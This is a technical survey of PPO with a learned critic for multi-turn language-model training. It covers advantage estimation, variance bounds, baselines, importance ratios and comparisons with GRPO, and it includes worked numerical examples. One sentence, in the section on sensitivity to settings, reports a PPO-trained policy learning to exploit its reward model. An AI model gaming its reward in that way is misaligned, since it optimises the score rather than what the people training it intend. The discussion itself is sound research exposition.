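# PPO with a learned critic for multi-turn language-model alignment: variance, implementation details and compute cost

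## How PPO with a critic trains a model over a conversation

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Developers of language models then adopted it for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards replies that people prefer. PPO trains two networks: the language model and a critic that predicts future reward. After DeepSeek's R1 model did well after training without a critic, much of the open-source community dropped the critic too, citing memory use, simpler code and the critic's unreliable predictions. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) recount that history in *To Critic Or Not To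 Critic* and note that critics have since come back with strong results.

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write, it draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Reinforcement learning calls this rule for choosing tokens a policy, and the model being trained is also called the actor. The training program has the policy write some text, scores it, and adjusts the network's weights so that tokens in high-scoring text become slightly more probable and tokens in low-scoring text slightly less. Nobody has to supply a correct answer, which is useful because people can often judge a reply they could not have written.

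### From one reply to many

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for later work with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example replies for supervised training and ranked replies the model had produced. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that gives a reply to a prompt a single numerical score. They then used PPO to train the policy to produce higher-scoring replies on about 31,000 prompts. The team defined "aligning" the model as making it act as its users intend, and judged this by whether it was helpful, honest and harmless.

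"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" describes its training setup as a bandit environment. The policy receives a prompt and writes one reply, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. This is convenient because training needs only a fixed list of prompts, with nobody playing the user. A prompt could include earlier dialogue (8.4% of the prompts used for the reward model were chat), but the policy's reply could not affect what the user did next.

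In a real conversation, the user's next message can depend on the model's last reply. *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), uses this dependence to distinguish interactive tasks from static ones. A clarifying question, for example, answers nothing by itself, so a reward model that sees only that reply may well score it low. But the question may elicit the fact that decides whether the conversation succeeds. Training on one reply at a time gives the question no credit for that later success.

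So the reward has to cover the whole trajectory, meaning one complete interaction from the first prompt to the final score, which makes it hard to tell which steps helped. *TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent that searches for the right item, opens the right page and picks the right colour, but then fails to press the buy button. The trajectory scores zero, so the three correct steps get the same score as the mistake. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each step contributed to the final score, and PPO uses the critic to do this.

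### Tokens as actions, turns as actions

Reinforcement learning needs a decision process, made up of the states the policy can be in, the actions it can take, and a rule for which state comes next. A conversation can be described as a decision process in two natural ways, and the choice changes the meaning of several formulas below.

The first treats each token as an action. The state is all the text so far, and each token the policy writes is added to it. When the policy finishes its message, a user or a tool answers, and the next state includes the whole reply. The horizon, or number of decisions in a trajectory, is the number of tokens the policy writes.

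The alternative is to treat the policy's entire reply in each turn as one action. The state is then the history up to and including the latest message from the user or tool, and the next state adds the policy's reply and the message that follows it. The horizon is the number of turns, which can be orders of magnitude smaller than the number of tokens. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with command-line agents, trajectories averaged 26 to 30 turns, within a context of up to 65,536 tokens.

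Both descriptions fit the same model, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. They differ in where the critic makes its predictions and what unit of text receives credit.

In a trajectory, the policy generates only its replies, any reasoning before them and its tool calls. The system prompt, the user's messages, search results and error logs come from outside. The policy receives this outside text as context, but the training code masks it by setting the loss on those tokens to zero. Because the policy did not generate these tokens, updating on them would only train it to imitate users and tools.

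Masking doesn't settle how to assign credit across the gap between replies. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, compare two ways of running token-level PPO over several turns. One copies the final reward onto the last token of every reply and treats each reply as a separate episode. The other joins all the policy's tokens into a single chain, linking the last token of one reply to the first token of the next. Papers may call either method "PPO". Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, object to the single chain because most of its steps add one token while a few add a whole tool output. They argue that this mixture makes the critic drift towards an averaged prediction, though whether that hurts in practice has to be tested by experiment.

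### The update

Let t number the decisions, whether tokens or turns. The state before decision t is sₜ, the action is aₜ, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to that action in that state. The policy gradient, the direction in which to move the network's weights, is

g = average over t of [ Aₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) points in the direction that makes action aₜ more probable. The advantage Aₜ is how much better the action turned out than expected at that point. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

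Using the plain reward instead of Aₜ would still give the right gradient on average, but with rewards of 0 and 1, every action in a successful trajectory would get the same weight, however easy the task. Subtracting a baseline, the expected reward, removes much of the resulting noise. It adds no bias as long as the baseline does not depend on the action being judged.

Sampling text from a large model is slow, so PPO takes several update steps on each batch. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the text. PPO tracks the drift with the importance ratio ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ), where μ is the policy that did the sampling, and it maximizes the clipped objective

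J = average over t of min[ ρₜAₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ ]

The clip function limits ρₜ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a token has a positive advantage, the token stops contributing to the gradient once training has raised its probability by 20%. With a negative advantage, the same happens once the probability has fallen by 20%. Taking the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms preserves the gradient when an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction, so later steps can correct it. At the first step on a fresh batch, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

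In the original tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues scaled scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping averaged −0.39, a figure brought below zero by one task, a running cheetah. These results are good evidence that unrestrained updates can wreck a policy, but they come from robotics tasks and networks with two layers of 64 units each, so they are weak evidence about the right ε for a language model.

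The choice between tokens and turns also affects clipping. A turn's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If every token in a 200-token reply has become 1% more probable, the reply's ratio is about 7.3, far outside the clipping range, though each token's ratio is still within it. In *Turn-PPO*, Li and colleagues mention taking the geometric average over the tokens as a remedy, which would bring the ratio back to 1.01. Chen and colleagues keep token-level ratios even where the credit comes from whole turns.

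### What the critic contributes

The critic takes the text up to some point and outputs one number, V(sₜ), its prediction of the total reward still to come. This prediction serves as the baseline. It can also replace rewards that have not yet arrived, which is called bootstrapping in reinforcement learning.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, worked out the standard way to mix the two uses, known as GAE. It starts from the one-step surprise

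δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward received right after decision t, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that come later. After the last decision the next value is zero. If the critic expected 0.4 before a turn and expects 0.6 after it, and no reward has arrived, the surprise with γ = 1 is +0.2. GAE then adds up the present and future surprises with shrinking weights:

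Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the sum gives to later steps. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage becomes the observed discounted reward minus V(sₜ). The critic then serves only as a baseline, so an inaccurate critic makes the gradient noisier but does not bias it. At λ = 0, the advantage is just δₜ, which is usually much less noisy, but an inaccurate critic biases the update. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise because no amount of extra data removes it.

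The effect of λ depends on whether a step is a turn or a token. With λ = 0.95 per turn, a surprise two turns later still counts for 90% of its size. If the same value applies per token, a surprise 100 tokens later counts for only 0.6%, so in most conversations the final reward would affect the opening message's advantages almost entirely through the critic's predictions. Chen and colleagues set both λ and γ to 0.95 for turns and to 1 for tokens. With a single reward at the end, the two ways of chaining tokens described above give the same advantages at that token-level setting and differ only when λ or γ is below 1.

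The critic learns by ordinary regression. Its loss is

L = average over t of ( V(sₜ) − Rₜ )²

and the target Rₜ is the advantage plus the critic's own earlier prediction for that state. With λ and γ at 1, this is simply the reward the trajectory went on to receive. The λ in the critic's target may differ from the λ in the policy's update, and Wei and colleagues, for instance, always use 1 for the critic.

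### The four networks

Classic RLHF uses four networks. Training updates the policy and the critic, while the reward model and the reference model, a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began, stay frozen. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) names the coordination of these four networks as one reason PPO is hard to run and scale.

The reference model is there to hold the policy back. At every token the training code subtracts from the reward the quantity

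β · log[ π(aₜ | sₜ) / πref(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where πref is the reference model's probability and β sets the strength of the penalty. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The reward model has only seen text of a certain kind, and a policy that wanders off may find strange replies that score well and please nobody. The penalty keeps it near familiar ground.

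The critic usually starts as a copy of the reward model, as in InstructGPT and in the experiments of Zheng and colleagues. It can be smaller than the policy. InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter critic with policies of up to 175 billion parameters, partly because the team found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was unstable. Agent tasks often need no reward model. Wei and colleagues, for example, reward their command-line agents using hidden tests on the final state of the machine.

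Each round of training starts with the policy generating a batch of trajectories. The reward model or a test scores them, and the reference model supplies the penalty. If the reward only marks success or failure, it goes on the last token of the trajectory. If there are rewards along the way, each goes on the last token of its own turn. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) uses this per-turn placement in its multi-turn version of PPO. The critic then makes its predictions, and GAE turns them into advantages. The code updates the policy and the critic, often several times, before discarding the batch and sampling a new one.

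### Three turns worked through

Suppose a customer wants a refund. In turn 1, the model asks for the order number and the customer supplies it. In turn 2, the model offers store credit and the customer objects. In turn 3, the model arranges the refund, and the conversation earns a reward of 1. The critic predicted a reward of 0.4 before turn 1, 0.6 before turn 2 and 0.3 before turn 3. We treat each of the model's turns as one action, set γ = 1 and ignore the KL penalty.

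The surprises are 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, then 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, and finally 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. GAE turns them into these advantages:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction before the turn | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Advantage, λ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| Advantage, λ = 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

At turn 2, training with λ = 1 makes the offer of store credit more likely, because the conversation ended well and the final reward was higher than the critic predicted. Training with λ = 0 makes the offer less likely, because the critic's estimate fell right after it. The advantage changes sign at λ = 3/7, or about 0.43. If the offer did damage, as the critic's estimate implied, a low λ assigns credit better than the final reward could, but if the estimate was wrong, a low λ discourages a good message. It is also possible that the offer was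 sensible and this customer happened to be cross. The drop from 0.6 to 0.3 covers the customer's answer as well as the model's message, and one trajectory cannot separate their effects.

The critic's training targets for the same conversation also depend on λ. At λ = 1, the target before every turn is 1, the reward received, and the critic's average squared error is about 0.34. At λ = 0, the targets are 0.6, 0.3 and 1, where the first two are the critic's own estimates at the following turn.

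Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does away with the critic. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, proposed it for mathematics problems, arguing that a reward on the last token alone makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO samples a group of trajectories from the same prompt and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. The original version then divides by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, objected that the division gives some questions more weight than others, and their variant leaves it out:

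A = r − r̄

Here r is the trajectory's reward and r̄ is the group mean. If half of the attempts at the refund succeed, r̄ is 0.5, and every turn of the successful conversation gets an advantage of +0.5, including the useful question, the doubtful offer and the solution. Every turn of a failed attempt gets −0.5. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would change these values to +1 and −1. If all attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

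This is cruder than the table above, but it is right on average. Over many attempts, a helpful message will appear more often in the successes than in the failures, so the sum of the updates will favour it. The group mean includes the trajectory's own reward, which slightly shortens the average gradient, as Wei and colleagues show, without changing its direction. GRPO assigns credit by averaging over many trajectories, while PPO relies on the critic's predictions to try to assign some of it from a single trajectory.

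### Noise, sensitivity and cost

People who call PPO difficult may mean any of three things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

Gradients are noisy because each batch is a finite sample, and a different batch from the same policy would have given a different update. This variance gets worse as the horizon grows, as described in the 2015 GAE paper. It would remain even if the code had no bugs and the hardware were free. Using more trajectories or a better baseline reduces it.

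Sensitivity to settings means that two runs of nominally the same algorithm can give different results because of choices such as whether to normalize the rewards or which checkpoint to start the critic from. More data may not help. When Zheng and colleagues ran a plain version of PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, the training loss stabilized and the reward rose, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 found the behaviour any better. The replies had become longer and more predictable, and the policy had learned to exploit the reward model, which a less noisy gradient would not have prevented.

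The critic also adds to memory use and computation, even when a run goes perfectly, because it is typically another network about the size of the policy, as Shao and colleagues point out. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts three copies of the language model in memory with a critic and two without, excluding the reward model. But GRPO, which has no critic, needs several trajectories per prompt, while PPO can manage with one, and a thirty-turn trajectory with a live tool may use more of the budget than anything else.

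## What theory says about variance as interactions get longer

A short calculation shows how the length of an interaction enters the variance of a policy gradient. Wei and colleagues set it out for language models, and it takes three steps. Start with the simplest estimator, which has no critic and no baseline. A trajectory of H decisions earns a total reward r, and its estimate of the gradient is

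ĝ = r · (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_H), where Xₜ = ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Statisticians call Xₜ the score.

First, the score averages to zero at every step over actions drawn from the policy, because the action probabilities always sum to 1: Σₐ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = Σₐ ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0.

The squared length of the sum expands into the squared lengths of the H individual scores plus cross terms Xⱼ · Xₜ, with j earlier than t. Xⱼ is already fixed when the policy draws action t, and Xₜ averages to zero whatever came before, so the cross terms average to zero. If the average squared length of each score is at most C, the squared length of the sum therefore averages at most CH. The sum behaves like a random walk, whose expected squared distance from the start grows in proportion to the number of steps.

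The last step brings in the reward. If r lies between 0 and 1, multiplying by it cannot lengthen the sum, so the variance V of one trajectory's estimate satisfies

V ≤ CH

If each step can earn up to r_max and the rewards add up, the total can reach H · r_max. Squaring that total contributes two more factors of H:

V ≤ C · r_max² · H³

The linear bound fits an agent whose work passes or fails a final test, while the cubic bound fits a dialogue whose turns are each scored and the scores summed.

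### Reading the bounds

The cubic bound looks alarming, but part of it is a matter of units. Dividing the accumulated reward by H puts the total back on a fixed scale and restores the linear bound. It also shrinks the true gradient g by the same factor H, so nothing has changed for an optimizer that ignores the length of the gradient. The more useful quantity is the noise scale ν, the variance divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For rewards between 0 and 1 it satisfies

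ν ≤ CH / ‖g‖² − 1

Averaging over B independent trajectories divides the variance by B. If the linear bound were tight and the magnitude of g stayed the same, increasing trajectory length from 1,000 to 30,000 tokens would require 30 times as many trajectories to keep the relative noise constant. Each trajectory would also be 30 times as long, so the policy would have to generate 900 times as many tokens.

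These are upper bounds, and real variance can be far lower. In the simulated control tasks of Wei and colleagues, it was between about 2% and 55% of CH. The proof assumes that the policy and the distribution of tasks are fixed and that C does not depend on H. For ν to grow no faster than H, the true gradient must also not shrink as trajectories lengthen. This last assumption is the most likely to fail in practice, because longer tasks may also be harder, and the gradient may be small when success is very rare.

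Measuring the horizon in turns instead of tokens does not lower the bound. H falls, but C rises to match because the score of a whole reply is the sum of its tokens' scores. Only the policy's own tokens enter this sum, so a long error log adds no terms, though it can still make the outcome less predictable.

When rewards arrive during an interaction, crediting each message only with later rewards reduces noise in the gradient without changing its average, because a message cannot affect rewards that came before it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, calculate that this roughly halves the reward-related noise over a trajectory if the rewards at each step vary about equally. It does not reduce noise when the only reward comes at the end.

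### What a baseline removes

Subtracting a baseline b(sₜ) from the reward doesn't change the average gradient, because the baseline is fixed before the policy draws aₜ, so b(sₜ) · Xₜ averages to zero. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves this for text generation. It also proves that a single reward for a whole response gives the correct gradient on average for every token, provided that reward equals the sum, discounted if necessary, of the individual tokens' true rewards. Under that condition, giving the reward only at the end adds variance but no bias.

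How much a baseline reduces the noise depends on the task. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and ignore any link between the reward and the size of the scores. Without a baseline, the noise is proportional to the average of r², which equals the success rate p. With p as the baseline, it is proportional to p(1 − p). At a success rate of 0.9, the baseline cuts the noise tenfold, from 0.9 to 0.09. At a success rate of 0.1, it is hardly worth having because it only cuts the noise from 0.1 to 0.09.

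On hard tasks, a single baseline per prompt removes little noise. The case for a critic is that its baseline can change as the conversation proceeds. For example, once a customer has accepted a refund, success is nearly certain, and subtracting the critic's estimate of 0.95 from the return leaves much less noise than subtracting the average for that kind of request. Under the same simplification, a critic that explains 60% of the variation in returns leaves 40% of the noise.

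The critic can use information hidden from the policy, such as a reference solution. Wei and colleagues note that this adds no bias to the baseline if, given the text so far, the hidden information is independent of the policy's current action. A simulated user's secret goal would meet this condition if it was fixed before the conversation began, but later turns of the conversation would not, because the current action influences them.

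### The optimal token baseline

The expected reward is not quite the best baseline. The noise from one trajectory depends on the size of its scores as well as its reward, so the baseline should fit most closely where the scores are large. For a single baseline per prompt, minimizing the average of (r − b)² · ‖X‖², where X is the summed score, gives

b* = E[ r · ‖X‖² ] / E[ ‖X‖² ]

The baseline b* is the average reward weighted by squared score. If half of all attempts succeed (reward 1) with a squared score of 1, and half fail (reward 0) with a squared score of 3, the plain average reward is 0.5 but b* is 0.25. Using b* as the baseline instead of the plain average lowers the average squared gradient from 0.5 to 0.375.

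Li and colleagues extend the idea to each token position. They let Wₜ be the sum of squared scores up to token t and Gₜ the reward still to come, and use

Bₜ = E[ Gₜ · Wₜ ] / E[ Wₜ ]

with both averages taken over a group of trajectories from the same prompt. Computing every token's score exactly would need a separate backward pass per token. They substitute a quantity that the model's output probabilities already supply, 1 − 2π(aₜ) + Σₐ π(a)². For a choice between two equally likely tokens it is 0.5. For a token with probability 0.99 and one alternative, it is 0.0002. A long stretch of boilerplate therefore adds very little to Wₜ, and by the same reasoning the number of uncertain choices may be a better guide to gradient noise than the raw token count.

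Li and colleagues' baseline is only approximately optimal. The exact optimum includes reward-weighted cross products between tokens' scores, and estimating them would require storing a gradient vector for every token. Li and colleagues approximate these terms by assuming that scores within a trajectory point in broadly similar directions. Taken literally, this assumption conflicts with the fact that unweighted cross products average to zero. They also assume that trajectories from the same prompt have similar amounts of squared score still to come, which lets them drop the future part of the sum. If instead the cross products vanish and the text so far determines the size of the next score, the optimum is the ordinary value function that a critic is trained to approximate.

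Bₜ also depends only on the prompt and the token position. Token 800 may fall in the second turn of one conversation and the sixth turn of another from the same prompt, and both get the same baseline, although a critic can assign them different values.

In its original tests, the method nevertheless did well on mathematics problems, where the model could use Python for up to five turns. Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, peaked at 41.5% on the AIME 2024 competition problems, against 27.6% with GRPO. Groups of 4 trajectories performed about as well as groups of 32 and used 68% fewer tokens. None of the competing methods had a trained critic, so the experiment shows that a better baseline helps, but not that it can replace a trained critic.

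### Why bootstrapping adds bias

At λ = 1, the advantage at each of the H steps includes all the uncertainty about the outcome that remains at that point, however good the baseline is. Bootstrapping targets the resulting growth in variance with H. With a perfect critic, γ = 1 and λ = 0, each advantage is the change in expected reward over one step. The expected sum of the squared advantages over a trajectory then equals the variance of the final reward. For a reward between 0 and 1, this is at most 0.25, regardless of the trajectory's length.

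If the critic's estimate is off by e(s) in state s, the average advantage at λ = 0 is off by e(sₜ₊₁) − e(sₜ). The second term does not bias the update, because it is only an error in the baseline. The first term depends on the action the policy took, so it changes which actions the update favours. For example, if the critic overrates every conversation that contains an apology by 0.1, the advantage of introducing an apology is 0.1 too high in every batch until the critic improves.

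Collecting more data does not help, as the mean squared error of a batch gradient makes plain:

E‖ĝ_B − g‖² = ‖bias‖² + V/B

A larger batch shrinks only the second term.

When λ is between 0 and 1, GAE mixes predictions from one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. With D decisions left, the harmful errors in these predictions have weights that sum to 1 − λ^(D−1), and the observed reward has the remaining weight, λ^(D−1). At λ = 1 the harmful errors disappear, which is why *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) describes that setting as unbiased and smaller values as more sensitive to critic error.

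*SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on convergence guarantees for training agents, bounds the bias of the advantage by the critic's largest error times (1 + γ − 2γλ)/(1 − γλ). For γ below 1, this factor falls towards 1 as λ rises. With γ = 1, the usual choice for language models, it equals 2 at every λ below 1, so the bound cannot help in choosing λ. The bound also includes the harmless baseline error, so it overstates the effect on the gradient.

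Discounting causes a different bias, which Schulman and colleagues point out is present even with a perfect critic, because setting γ below 1 changes the objective. The gradient then largely leaves out effects that arrive more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps after an action. At γ = 0.99 per token, that is 100 tokens, which is shorter than many single replies.

### λ over thousands of tokens

A λ inherited from robotics, where trajectories are often a few hundred steps long, behaves very differently over text. This table gives the weight λⁿ that GAE places on a surprise n steps ahead, with γ = 1:

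| λ | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | about 10⁻²²³ |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.999888 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.33 |

With λ = 0.95 applied per turn, a reward ten turns away keeps a weight of about 0.6, but with the same λ applied per token, a reward 1,000 tokens away has almost no direct influence. Information about the outcome must then reach early tokens through the critic's predictions.

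In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) chose the last row's value, λ = 0.999888, so that the first token of an 8,192-token response would keep about 40% of the final reward's signal. On a set of reasoning tasks, it produced clearly higher reward than λ = 1, averaged over two training runs, even though the two values differ by only about 0.0001. A search over round numbers can easily miss the useful range, and they note that the DeepSeek-R1 report compared only 0.95 and 1 for long sequences.

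Length-adaptive GAE, which Wei and colleagues take from an earlier method called VAPO, sets λ from the length of each trajectory:

λ(H) = 1 − 1/(αH), for αH > 1

With λ = 1 − 1/(αH), the observed reward has weight λ^(H−1) at the first step, which approaches e^(−1/α) for large H. This minimum weight therefore no longer depends on length. It is about 0.00005 for α = 0.1, 0.14 for α = 0.5 and 0.51 for α = 1.5. At a step 30% of the way back from the end, the weight is about e^(−0.3/α), whether that distance is 300 or 3,000 tokens. The setting in *Le Critique* corresponds to α of about 1.1 at its full length.

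The adaptive rule solves the vanishing-reward problem, but it can bring back some of the variance that a fixed λ suppressed as interactions get longer. With a fixed λ, GAE looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − λ) steps however long the trajectory is, while with the adaptive rule it looks ahead about αH steps. The choice of α still depends on how much one trusts the critic.

### When the noisier estimator wins

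Mean squared error mixes two kinds of mistake, pointing the wrong way and having the wrong length. Popular optimizers largely ignore the length of the gradient, so Wei and colleagues look at direction alone. They describe an estimator by two numbers. One is its directional accuracy c, the cosine between its average gradient and the true gradient, and the other is its noise scale ν. For a batch of B trajectories, the expected cosine with the true gradient is approximately

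c / √(1 + ν/B)

The formula divides the batch gradient's average component along the true gradient by its root-mean-square length. The batch gradient is its mean, μ, plus sampling noise, so the component averages c‖μ‖ and the squared length averages ‖μ‖²(1 + ν/B). The approximation is good when the batch gradient's length varies little from batch to batch, and it closely matched measured cosines in the control tasks.

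When B is far below ν, the cosine is about c√(B/ν), and noise dominates. When B is far above ν, the cosine levels off at c. A method with lower noise but a bias in direction can therefore lead at small batches and lose at large ones. If PPO has both the lower c and the lower ν, and leads at small batches, GRPO overtakes it at

B* = (c²_PPO · ν_GRPO − c²_GRPO · ν_PPO) / (c²_GRPO − c²_PPO)

In an example with invented values, a heavily bootstrapped PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 500, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000. The crossover is (0.64 × 4,000 − 500)/0.36, or about 5,700 trajectories. A PPO with a higher λ might have c = 0.95 and ν = 2,000, which moves the crossover to about 16,500.

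| Trajectories per batch | PPO, c = 0.8, ν = 500 | PPO, c = 0.95, ν = 2,000 | GRPO, c = 1, ν = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 2,048 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 65,536 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

With 128 trajectories, the biased estimator aligns with the true gradient about twice as well as the unbiased one, and GRPO would need about 600 trajectories to match it. The biased estimator is the worst of the three at 65,536 trajectories, and more sampling cannot raise its alignment above 0.8.

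Doubling both noise scales doubles the crossover. If ν grew in proportion to H for both methods, making the interaction ten times longer would raise the crossover from 5,700 to 57,000 trajectories. The bounds allow such growth but do not imply it. They also apply only to the plain estimator at the start of this section, not to PPO's bootstrapped advantages or GRPO's group average.

GRPO has c = 1 only without the division by the group's standard deviation, because that division can change the direction. Its ν also depends on the group size, because trajectories that share a baseline are not independent.

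### Importance ratios multiply

The analysis so far assumes that the current policy generated the text, which is no longer true after PPO's first update on a batch. Correcting exactly for the mismatch adds a second source of variance.

The product of the importance ratios up to and including token t, ρ₁ρ₂…ρₜ, measures how much more or less likely the current policy is to write the text so far than the policy that sampled it. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that weighting token t by this product gives an unbiased gradient when the advantages are exact. Ratios after token t average 1, so including them would only add noise.

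Even the running product becomes unusable over long text. Assume that the logarithms of the ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 0.02, and that each ratio averages 1. The variance of a product of n ratios is then

e^(0.0004n) − 1

This variance is about 0.04 over 100 tokens and about 54 over 10,000. At 10,000 tokens the average weight is still 1, but the median has dropped to 0.14, so most trajectories contribute very little and a few contribute a great deal. A common rule of thumb divides the number of samples by one plus the variance, which makes a batch of 1,024 such trajectories worth about 19 equally weighted ones.

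PPO avoids this by using only the current token's ratio, ρₜ, whose variance in this example is 0.0004 at both the first token and the ten-thousandth. This introduces a bias, because PPO corrects for the change in the token's probability but not for the change in the probability of reaching that point in the conversation. If the new policy has become much less likely to offer store credit, PPO still trains on the angry replies to store credit as often as they occurred under the old policy.

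*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows when this is acceptable. If we write each ratio as 1 + δₜ, the full product equals 1 plus the sum of the δₜ, plus terms that multiply two or more of them together. Using the per-token objective amounts to dropping those last terms. The approximation is good if the total drift over the trajectory is small, which small drift at each token does not guarantee. For the 200-token reply described earlier, the approximation gives 3, while the true ratio is about 7.3.

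*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between the real change in expected reward and the change that the per-token objective predicts. If δ is now the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies at any token, the classical bound over T tokens is T(T − 1)δ. For T = 4,096 and δ = 0.0001, this equals 1,677, which is useless when the reward cannot exceed 1. The paper derives a tighter bound that grows as T^(3/2) and gives 35. Another grows in proportion to T and gives 4.1 under further assumptions about how little the policies differ overall. Even 4.1 is too large to guarantee that an update helps. These are worst cases, and ordinary updates may do much better, but PPO has no proof of steady improvement at such lengths.

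Clipping does not repair this, because it stops some tokens from contributing to the gradient but leaves the two policies as far apart as they were. It also doesn't limit the update when the advantage is negative and the ratio is large, because PPO then keeps the unclipped term so that later steps can correct the policy. But the programs that sample text and train the model often compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights, and occasionally very different ones. If the sampler gave such a token probability 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900, and the numerical discrepancy produces a huge update.

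Li, Liu and colleagues propose discarding any trajectory in which a single token exceeds a divergence limit. Over long interactions, this could discard most trajectories. If one token in 10,000 exceeded the limit at random, only about 37% of 10,000-token trajectories would survive. Zhang and colleagues instead keep the running product of the ratios and widen the clipping limits with the square root of the position. A third approach takes the geometric mean of the ratios, which is stable but again biased. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to whole turns.

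### Adaptive optimizers, stale data and a moving critic

The cosine formula ranks steps taken directly along the batch gradient. Language-model training mostly uses AdamW, which averages recent gradients and divides each weight's average by the typical size of its gradient. The crossover formula doesn't account for the effects of either operation. Averaging acts somewhat like a larger batch, so the noise in any one batch may matter less than the formula implies. Division can make noise matter more, because it can give a weight whose gradient is mostly noise nearly as large a step as one with a clear signal.

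Stale data also weaken the proof that baselines add no bias. With unclipped per-token ratios the proof still holds, because weighting by ρₜ makes the score average to zero again. Clipping removes some actions from that average, so it is no longer exactly zero, and a baseline can shift the gradient's direction. *The Optimal Token Baseline* includes a version for stale data, but its derivation assumes that this shift is negligible.

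Finally, all these results assume a fixed policy and critic, while PPO changes both. Each update alters the conversations that the critic must predict, so its errors change, and so do c and ν. The baseline also stops being independent of the actions if the training code fits the critic to a batch before computing that batch's advantages, because the critic then already reflects the actions' outcomes. To avoid this, Wei and colleagues compute the advantages first in their control tasks. Even then, the crossover formula describes only one moment in training, after which PPO and GRPO may produce quite different policies.

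## Measurements of critics and of failing training runs

Whether a critic helps depends on how large its errors are, which cannot be determined from theory. Researchers measure these errors in two ways. They compare the critic's predictions with the rewards already collected during training, which takes almost no extra compute. They also compare its predictions with the policy's success rate over many restarts from the middle of a response, which takes a lot of compute but comes close to the true value.

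### Explained variance

The cheap measurement is explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that the critic predicts:

EV = 1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

Here G is the return a trajectory received, V is the critic's prediction, and the variances are taken over a batch. Suppose four conversations earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the critic predicted 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The rewards have a variance of 0.25 and the prediction errors a variance of 0.1, so EV is 0.6. A critic that predicted 0.5 every time would have an EV of 0, and one that made the same four predictions in reverse order would have an EV of −1. When EV is negative, subtracting the critic's prediction from the return leaves more variance than subtracting a constant.

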